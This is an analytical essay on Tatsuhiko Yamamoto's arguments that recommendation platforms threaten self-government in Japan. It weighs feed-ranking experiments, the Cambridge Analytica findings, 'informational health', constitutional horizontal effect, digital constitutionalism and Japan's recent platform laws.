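If companies influence what people want, a free vote gives less assurance that citizens govern themselves. Yamamoto and Kawashima express this concern in terms borrowed from Yukichi Fukuzawa, the nineteenth-century founder of Keio, who advocated national independence from the great powers. They argue that individuals now also need independence from the platforms that they are constantly connected to and that influence their minds.

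In December 2024 Yamamoto listed the pandemic, the Noto earthquake and that autumn's general election as occasions when disinformation caused serious trouble in Japan. He also mentioned the attacks on the US Capitol in 2021 and on Brazil's government buildings in 2023. Both attacks involved disinformation, but also a defeated president's refusal to accept the result. The examples can't show how much recommendation systems contributed.

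Tanihara's survey of the July 2025 upper house election found that voters in their sixties and seventies relied on television and newspapers and tended to support the older parties. Those in their forties and younger relied on YouTube and X and tended to support two newer parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Sanseito. People who clipped others' footage had made more than 40 per cent of the election videos on YouTube. This looks like the loss of a shared public that Yamamoto fears. However, age could explain both media use and voting, turnout rose by about six percentage points, and Tanihara doubts that young people were voting carelessly.

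Yamamoto took the argument further in July 2026 at the Science Council of Japan's *International Conference on Science and Technology for Sustainability 2026* (2026), which was about trust in science. He warned of "religious wars" arising from an information space in which stories that move people spread better than evidence. His abstract says generative AI speeds this up in two ways. People hand their thinking over to it, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, and it can enclose them in an "ultimate filter bubble" that offers emotional comfort in place of evidence. He therefore wants law to adopt a picture of the person as more vulnerable, which he calls "Autonomous Individual 2.0".

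### What Cambridge Analytica achieved

Yamamoto's main example of platforms influencing how people think is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In his lectures, he reports the allegation that it used Facebook data to find people who were easily fooled and showed them more fake news. He also quotes Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed the firm, calling its methods a psychological weapon of mass destruction. Yamamoto concludes from this that algorithms can intervene deeply in people's thinking and control it.

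Facebook users' data was misused. A personality quiz app harvested information on up to 87 million of them, most of whom had never used the app. But Britain's Information Commissioner, who seized Cambridge Analytica's servers, reported in October 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard and used widely available software. Her investigators found that the firm had probably exaggerated how much it knew about American voters and that some of its own staff doubted its predictions. They also found that it had done no significant work on the Brexit referendum. They did not try to measure how many votes the firm changed in the United States, and nobody has shown that it changed any meaningful number.

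Better tests of profiling give mixed results. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz and colleagues, 2017) reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities led to up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics replied that Facebook's delivery system chose who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued about politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The chatbots changed minds, but tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to the effect on average. Yamamoto may have more reason to worry about persuasion by machines than about psychological profiling.

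### Experiments on the feed

Several research teams have tested ranking by randomly giving some users a different feed. Twitter ran an early test of this kind, keeping about 1 per cent of its users on a feed without personalised ranking. Huszár and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to show that ranking boosted right-wing politicians' posts more than left-wing politicians' posts in six of seven countries. Toriumi and colleagues say in their joint statement that right-wing posts were four times more likely to appear, but that is roughly the gap for Canada alone. The comparison measured only what people saw, so it doesn't show whether ranking changed their beliefs.

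*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. They moved some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Yamamoto's claim that ranking captures attention. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, so the company's ranking had been limiting some bad information. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

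Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, tested the effect of echo chambers. In a study of 23,000 users, they reduced some users' exposure to content from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months, and found no effect on eight measures of attitude. Both results are evidence against the simple claim that feeds make people partisan. But Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. The experiments also changed only a few people's feeds, while nearly everyone else in the country kept theirs.

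More recent experiments have found larger effects. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's ranking selected for 806 users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the ranked ones expressed anger, against 52 per cent of the latest ones, and users did not prefer the ranked political posts. This is about the closest evidence there is for Yamamoto's claim that feeds serve people's reflexes rather than what they would choose on reflection.

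Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign. For ten days, some saw fewer posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes, and others saw more. On a 100-point scale, feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer among those who saw fewer of these posts and about two points colder among those who saw more. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. Because they designed the ranking themselves, the result is better evidence of what a company could do to its users than of what X was doing.

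In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a feed ranked by X's algorithm or a time-ordered one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance and hostility to opponents did not measurably change.

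Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may help explain why the Meta experiments found so little effect, since they removed the ranking for people who had already used it for years. It also complicates Tanihara's idea of "complicity", because a user's choices may result from what the algorithm showed her earlier.

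The evidence is weaker for YouTube, the platform that matters most for Japanese elections. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a site built to resemble YouTube. The recommendations influenced what people watched but had little effect on their policy views, at least in the short term.

These experiments show that platforms influence people, but they do not show that platforms govern them. Ranking changes how long people stay and what they see, and it can sometimes shift their opinions by a few points, which could matter in a close election if the shifts lasted and all went the same way. None of the experiments measured whether years of scrolling weaken people's ability to deliberate, which is central to Yamamoto's argument. None could detect changes that affect everyone at once, such as politicians learning to speak in ways that suit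 short clips. Nearly all the participants were American adults.

Japanese opponents of regulation had already pointed to the lack of evidence. In June 2023 the Japan Association of New Economy reminded the communications ministry that a ministry panel had heard the effects of echo chambers and filter bubbles were still limited. Toriumi and colleagues also concede in a footnote that claims about online polarisation need careful empirical research.

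### Informational health

Yamamoto's remedy is informational health, which he developed with Fujio Toriumi, a computational social scientist at the University of Tokyo. *Informational Health* (Toriumi and Yamamoto, 2024) presents it to English readers as a way to reduce the risks of the information space. Yamamoto considers people informationally healthy when they take in a balanced variety of information, or pay attention to whether it is genuine and safe, and so gain "immunity" to falsehood and can each pursue the happiness they seek.

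Yamamoto's slides on the 2023 version of the joint statement, *On the Release of "Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech" ver. 2.0*, report a survey in which about 70 per cent of respondents had never heard of filter bubbles or echo chambers. About half nevertheless said the news they saw leaned one way politically.

His model is *shokuiku*, Japan's programme of food education. A 2004 report from the National Diet Library listed the worries behind it, including unbalanced diets, people eating alone and too many claims about which foods were good or bad. Yamamoto suggests replacing "food" with "information" throughout. People now feel slightly guilty about eating instant noodles every day, even though nobody banned them, and he would like people to feel the same way about their feeds.

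At the roundtable after his 2024 lectures, an information-law researcher found the analogy attractive but doubted that it would work, because nutritionists broadly agree on what a balanced diet is, while no one can say what a balanced diet of politics is or who should decide. This is a strong objection, and Yamamoto has only a partial answer. His definition requires variety and attention to sources, and doesn't prescribe a mixture of left and right. The joint statement also offers informational health to those who want it and warns that strict legal control could become censorship. But a platform that promises "balance" still has to decide which views to include, and whether to include fringe beliefs such as a flat earth.

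Others ask why a comfortable feed is a problem. Yamamoto's students ask him this, and a constitutional lawyer at the roundtable admitted not knowing how to answer when young people raised it. A corporate researcher there said platforms gave ordinary people more in return for their data than the state did, and that it was hard to feel what had been lost. Yamamoto grants that telling people what to enjoy is delicate. He sees a basic choice between adding up pleasures, as utilitarians do, and a richer account of a good life, such as John Rawls's. He also tells the students about the genetics book. He warns that filter bubbles suit oppressive governments, although that gives a contented user no personal reason to change.

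Yamamoto likes the idea of a mental vaccine, in which people learn the tricks of disinformation before they meet them. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested short lessons of this kind as YouTube advertisements. Viewers tested within a day were about 5 per cent better at recognising the tricks, a useful but limited improvement.

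Yamamoto thinks education can't do everything, because human reason has limits. He cites Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he couldn't resist the Sirens, and argues that good design would let people restrain themselves in the same way. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and let some of them set daily limits on distracting apps. This group's use fell by 16 per cent, and the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of all social media use. These findings support Yamamoto's view that people struggle to restrain themselves and that design can help. Such limits also avoid the argument about political balance, because users choose them for themselves.

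A company can also make people pause before they post without asking whether they want this. Since 2024, Yahoo! News in Japan has used AI to detect comments that others may find unpleasant and prompt the writer to check the wording before posting. The company's representative at the Keio University roundtable said such comments fell by about 24 per cent in the four weeks after the change, compared with the four weeks before. The comparison had no control group, so other events may explain part of the fall.

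Odysseus himself ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. A philosopher at the 2024 roundtable doubted that the story fits internet users, because they are often the crew and sometimes the Sirens too. A lawyer there, for example, loses half an hour to TikTok and worries about the children, but has to compete for attention online to bring in clients.

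## Whether constitutional principles can bind private companies

Limits that users choose for themselves will achieve little if companies profit from weakening them. Yamamoto therefore also needs a way to hold the companies to constitutional principles, but the law offers little direct help because a constitution mainly restrains the state. A citizen can invoke Article 21 of Japan's constitution, which protects free expression, if the government deletes her post because of its opinions, but if X deletes it, she can rely only on her contract with X, whose terms the company wrote.

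Some constitutional provisions bind private parties as well as the state. Japanese lawyers generally accept that the constitution's ban on bondage and its guarantee of workers' right to organise apply to private employers. South Africa's bill of rights binds companies wherever the nature of a right allows it. Japan's Supreme Court, however, has mostly declined to read the Japanese constitution as binding private parties.

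### The Mitsubishi Plastics judgment

Horizontal effect is the application of constitutional rights between private parties. The leading Japanese case began in 1963, when Mitsubishi Plastics hired a new graduate, Tatsuo Takano, for a trial period. It then refused to keep him because he had concealed his part in student protests. Takano argued that the company had violated his rights to equality and freedom of thought.

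In December 1973 the Supreme Court held that these rights govern relations between the state and individuals and do not apply directly between private parties. It added that the company had its own constitutional freedoms and could lawfully turn away an applicant because of his beliefs. But the court accepted that rights can affect private relations indirectly, either through a statute or when judges bring constitutional values into general clauses of the Civil Code, such as Article 90, which voids contracts that offend public policy. The court sent Takano's case back because ending a trial period is closer to dismissal than to a refusal to hire. The parties settled in 1976, and he returned to work.

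Courts can use indirect effect to invalidate a company's rules. In 1981 Japan's Supreme Court used Article 90 of the Civil Code to strike down a Nissan rule that made women retire five years earlier than men. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used a similar method against Facebook in July 2021. It accepted that Facebook could ban hate speech that German law permits, but it voided Facebook's terms on this because they did not promise to tell users about deletions or to hear them before suspending an account. The judges applied the ordinary law of unfair contract terms and weighed users' free speech against the company's own freedoms.

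Japan's main platform cases concern people who want content removed. In 2017 the Supreme Court refused to make Google remove search results about a man's arrest. It said removal requires that the person's privacy clearly outweigh the reasons for showing the results, partly because search supports the flow of information online. In 2022 it ordered Twitter to delete posts about another man's arrest, without saying that Twitter plays a similar role. Kento Yamamoto, another constitutional lawyer with the same surname as Tatsuhiko, questions whether the court should treat the two services differently. Neither case helps a user whose feed makes her angrier every day, since she would struggle to show which of her legal interests the company had harmed.

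### Platforms have freedoms too

Mitsubishi Plastics won partly because it had freedoms of its own, and platforms can make the same argument. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a company exercises editorial judgement when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards. A state may not override that judgement merely to make public debate more balanced.

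Kagan said the court was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately asked whether a company still expresses anything when it leaves decisions about content to AI. Both remarks leave room for Yamamoto's doubt that a feed built on people's reflexes counts as speech.

Lower courts have since used *Moody* against platforms as well as for them. In 2024 an appeals court denied TikTok protection under Section 230, reasoning that if recommendations are a company's own speech, a law about other people's speech cannot protect the company from liability for them. In September 2025 another appeals court declined to block most of a California law that restricts "addictive" feeds for children, because it was not persuaded that every personalised feed is expression.

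Japan's Supreme Court has also said that search results are partly Google's own expression. But Japan already requires broadcasters to be politically fair, so a Japanese law regulating feeds would probably face a weaker free-speech objection than an American one.

### Four routes to the same end

Constitutional values could reach platforms in four ways: courts could apply rights to companies, legislatures could pass laws, companies could set up their own institutions, or states and platforms could check each other through a separation of powers. The German judgment shows what courts can do, and the EU's Digital Services Act is the fullest example of legislation.

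The best-known company institution is Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created on the advice of Noah Feldman, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, and funds through a trust. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the board's advice on policy. In May 2021 the board upheld Donald Trump's suspension but objected that Meta had made it indefinite, a penalty that Meta's rules did not include. Meta then changed the suspension to two years.

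The board has much less influence over the rules themselves. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure, but it had no power to stop the changes. Yamamoto uses the board in his comparison with the Church, but he seems wise not to offer it as a safeguard.

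Yamamoto's concordat model falls under the separation of powers. At the roundtable after his lectures, a constitutional lawyer added that a single state may be too weak to uphold its side of a concordat. The lawyer said that the EU can manage platforms because it is a group of states, while Japan's communications ministry would probably be ignored if it made demands alone. Japan would therefore need to work through bodies such as the G7 or the United Nations and bring the companies into negotiations.

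### What Yamamoto would change

Yamamoto's most ambitious suggestion is to debate whether the constitution should include a right to informational self-determination, which is a person's right to decide how far information about them is shared and used. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised such a right in 1983. When Japan's Supreme Court upheld a national network of residents' records in 2008, it recognised only a freedom from having personal information disclosed without good reason.

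An amendment would need the support of two-thirds of the members of each house and a majority in a referendum, and Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution. Even if one passed, under the Mitsubishi Plastics judgment the new right would restrain the state directly and Google only indirectly, unless the text said that it bound companies. It could still give legislators a firmer basis for privacy laws and judges a stronger value to weigh in private disputes.

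For ordinary legislation, Yamamoto favours compulsory transparency and would leave much of the rest to co-regulation, in which the state sets aims and companies work out the details under public supervision. This reduces the risk of censorship because officials do not decide which posts may stay, but companies may end up writing the rules. A constitutional lawyer at the roundtable worried that this could happen under "agile governance", the economy ministry's policy of revising rules quickly as technology changes, because no statute sets the policy's basic framework.

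Yamamoto also points out that Japan lacks an equivalent of America's Lobbying Disclosure Act, which makes lobbyists register and report their clients and spending. Such a law might have shown who lobbied against the planned consent rule for browsing data in 2022. It would not have reduced the companies' influence by itself, since they spend heavily on lobbying in Washington even with the disclosure law in place.

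### Sending the contact-tracing terms to the Diet

Yamamoto proposes treating the state's agreements with platforms like diplomacy. Article 72 of Japan's constitution has the prime minister report on foreign relations to the Diet, the national parliament. Article 73 lets the cabinet conclude treaties but requires the Diet's approval, beforehand or, depending on circumstances, afterwards. Yamamoto argues that if the state negotiates with platforms as it does with other powers, it should report its promises to the Diet and accept the Diet's control. He acknowledges that national security will require some secrecy.

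He briefly applies this idea to the COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Under it, the cabinet would have sent the Diet the conditions that Apple and Google set for using their system in May 2020. A useful report would also have explained what officials had originally planned, whether Japan could build an app without the companies, and what would happen if they changed their terms. Instead, an opposition member, Kazuma Nakatani, had to ask how the government had reached its decision, and Yamamoto found the answers inadequate.

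It is less clear whether the Diet should also have voted. Since 1974 Japanese governments have sought the Diet's approval for an international agreement if it requires legislation, creates new spending obligations or has great political importance. The app was voluntary and needed no new statute, so under the first two tests the cabinet could probably have accepted the terms and simply reported them. The best argument for a vote is that the terms were politically important, because they settled how Japan would balance privacy against public health.

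A vote would probably not have changed the terms. Apple and Google were offering much the same conditions everywhere, and Britain abandoned its own design that June. The Diet could have refused the terms, but Japan would then have faced the same difficulties as France. The main benefit would have been accountability. The Diet sat until 17 June, two days before the app's release, so ministers could have defended their choice in public first, and members could have used that record when the app failed. Reporting the terms would not have revealed the fault on Android phones, but a duty to report results might have exposed it sooner.

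The comparison with treaties is imperfect because a company can often revise its terms alone, while a state generally needs its partner's consent to change a treaty. Ministries also routinely accept terms of service and buy cloud computing, and Yamamoto does not say which deals would be important enough to go to the Diet. But his proposal has the considerable legal advantage of needing no theory of horizontal effect, because it places the duty on the cabinet, which the constitution already binds.

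### The dispute over digital constitutionalism

Scholars disagree about whether "constitutional" is the right word for rules on private companies. Edoardo Celeste defends the term in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*. He thinks constitutional law had answers to the problems of the pre-digital world, even if they often failed in practice, and that digital technology has upset this balance. In his view, digital constitutionalism translates the old principles into rules for the new conditions. Giovanni De Gregorio, another leading supporter, presents it as a middle course between leaving technology to the market and putting the state in charge, and sees the EU's recent laws as part of it.

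Róisín Costello objects that company policies respect fundamental rights but lack the structural limits on power, binding rules, and clear, non-arbitrary enforcement that make a constitution. Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller warn of "constitutions without constitutionalism", in which the language of rights makes private rule look legitimate. The Oversight Board is clearly open to both criticisms.

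Petros Terzis goes further and rejects digital constitutionalism. He argues that law helped build the companies' power. European regulators, for instance, approved Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008. If proponents of a digital constitution take that power as given, people may get better cookie banners but never decide whether companies should track them.

*Critique of digital constitutionalism* (Golia, 2023) proposes repairs to the idea. Golia thinks its supporters rely too much on a liberal picture in which rational individuals defend their rights in court. His example is *Lloyd v Google*, a British case about more than four million people whose data Google had allegedly used without consent. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that people could not claim compensation merely for losing control of their data, and that the claim could not proceed for the whole group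 without proof of what had happened to each member. Golia also wants limits on the drive for profit, as well as on political power, to come from within society, with the state keeping a central role.

Celeste replies that he uses constitutionalism to test companies, not to endorse them. He also thinks the definitions vary because the subject is complicated. In *Reimagining digital constitutionalism* (2025), Yilma answers that critics have confused the project with company policy. It grew out of "internet bills of rights", which campaigners, parliaments and international bodies also wrote, especially after Snowden's revelations in 2013. Yilma, a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network, calls it an unfinished discourse that aims to influence law gradually. On this view, the Oversight Board is not an example of digital constitutionalism.

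This answers Costello well, but it makes the idea much more modest. A discourse can persuade legislators, as Yilma says the bills of rights did, but it gives a judge no rule to apply. It also does little to answer Terzis, because campaigners can write admirable declarations while the business model stays the same.

Some of these criticisms apply to Yamamoto. The concordat model could give companies legitimacy they have not earned, because it involves negotiating with Google as if it were a foreign power. Golia's doubts about the rational individual count against informational self-determination, which depends on people making careful choices about their data, something Yamamoto himself doubts they can do.

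Other criticisms do not apply to Yamamoto. He does not mistake company rules for a constitution, and he recognises that the state helped create the platforms' power when he compares Section 230 to a grant of land. The objection that constitutionalism concerns only the state does not count against the Diet proposal, which is about restraining the government.

### Japanese alternatives

Several Japanese scholars would take a different approach. Masahiko Kinoshita, a constitutional lawyer, looks to economic regulation. A competition authority can act against a company's market power without deciding whether the company resembles a state or judging the content of posts. But competition alone may not solve the problem Yamamoto cares about most, since several smaller companies could compete for attention just as fiercely as one large company.

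Mizutani, writing about the Digital Services Act in 2023, argues that an approach based on individual rights has blind spots and considers models based on the separation of powers as an alternative. For example, a harm to millions of people may be too small or too hard to prove for any one of them, as the *Lloyd* case illustrates. Mizutani still sees room for separation-of-powers models within digital constitutionalism. His argument supports Yamamoto's interest in checks between institutions more than Yamamoto's interest in a new individual right.

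Kento Yamamoto has moved towards a more specific legal argument. In *Digital Constitutionalism and Japanese Constitutional Law Studies* (2023), he described digital constitutionalism as both an aim and an umbrella term for research. In his February 2026 article, he concedes that constitutional lawyers were already thinking about private power, and about controlling it through legislation, before the term existed. He then asks whether the reasons for regulating broadcasting could also justify regulating platforms.

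The traditional reasons for regulating broadcasting are that frequencies are scarce and that broadcasting strongly influences society. Platforms don't need frequencies, but users have few real alternatives because networks tend towards monopoly. Influence is harder to use as a justification. Critics have long said that nobody has proved television is specially powerful, and Kento Yamamoto accepts that the same objection applies to social media. The feed experiments have since measured some effects, but he asks how much influence would be enough to justify regulation.

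Yamamoto finds more promise in an argument by Nobuyoshi Ashibe, a leading post-war constitutional scholar. Ashibe feared that commercial broadcasters would chase ratings until their programmes were all alike. Critics replied that broadcasters don't know exactly what viewers want, so they spread their risk by offering variety. Platforms know far more about each user, and offering variety may reduce the attention they get. Two people's feeds can look quite different even when the company chose everything in both for the same reason.

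Japan's Broadcasting Act requires main broadcasters to balance news, education, culture and entertainment, and to publish how much time they give to each. Kento Yamamoto suggests a similar duty for a platform's default feed. Users could still switch to a feed that maximises attention. Companies would publish their categories and proportions, and a body like the broadcasters' programme councils could supervise them. The state might also make the platforms' immunity from liability for users' posts conditional on such a system.

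This partly answers the objection to informational health that nobody can define a balanced political diet, because the law would balance kinds of content, not political views. But someone would still have to decide what counts as news. Broadcasting also gives a reason for caution, since in 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and later prime minister, said the government could order a broadcaster off the air for repeated political unfairness. Kento Yamamoto warns against categories that let a government exclude inconvenient views. He thinks a rule about what platforms promote is less dangerous than a ban on speech. That is true, but such a rule could still limit a post's influence by keeping people from seeing it.

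### What Japan has enacted

Japan has mostly passed laws that address one problem at a time. Since 2021, a transparency law has required the largest online shopping malls and app stores to disclose their key terms, including the main factors in their rankings, and to report each year to the economy ministry. The ministry publishes an assessment, but the companies largely decide how to improve. The law is close to the co-regulation Yamamoto wants, but it was designed to protect businesses that sell through platforms and does not cover social media feeds.

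The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, regulates social media. The communications ministry first designated Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X as subject to it. Designated companies must let people request the removal of posts that violate someone's rights, such as defamatory posts, and generally tell the person their decision within seven days. They must also employ people with relevant expertise, publish their standards for removal, notify users whose posts they take down and report on their work every year. A company that defies a ministry order can be fined up to ¥100 million (roughly $650,000), which is a trivial sum for Google.

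The Act makes content removal more transparent and gives users some of the procedural protection that the German court required of Facebook. Unlike the Digital Services Act, it does not require companies to explain how they rank posts, assess the risks of their feeds or offer a feed without profiling. It mainly makes removal, which Yamamoto compares to whack-a-mole, faster and fairer. The working group he chairs published an interim report on illegal and harmful information in September 2025.

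Japan's 2025 AI law is even less strict. It calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The competition law that opened iPhones to rival app stores is much stricter, with fines of 20 per cent of the relevant Japanese sales. It is closer to Kinoshita's approach than to Yamamoto's.

As of late 2026, Japan has some of the transparency Yamamoto wants and a limited form of co-regulation. It has not put informational self-determination into its constitution or passed a general law on lobbying disclosure. Ministers can still accept a platform's conditions without reporting them to the Diet.
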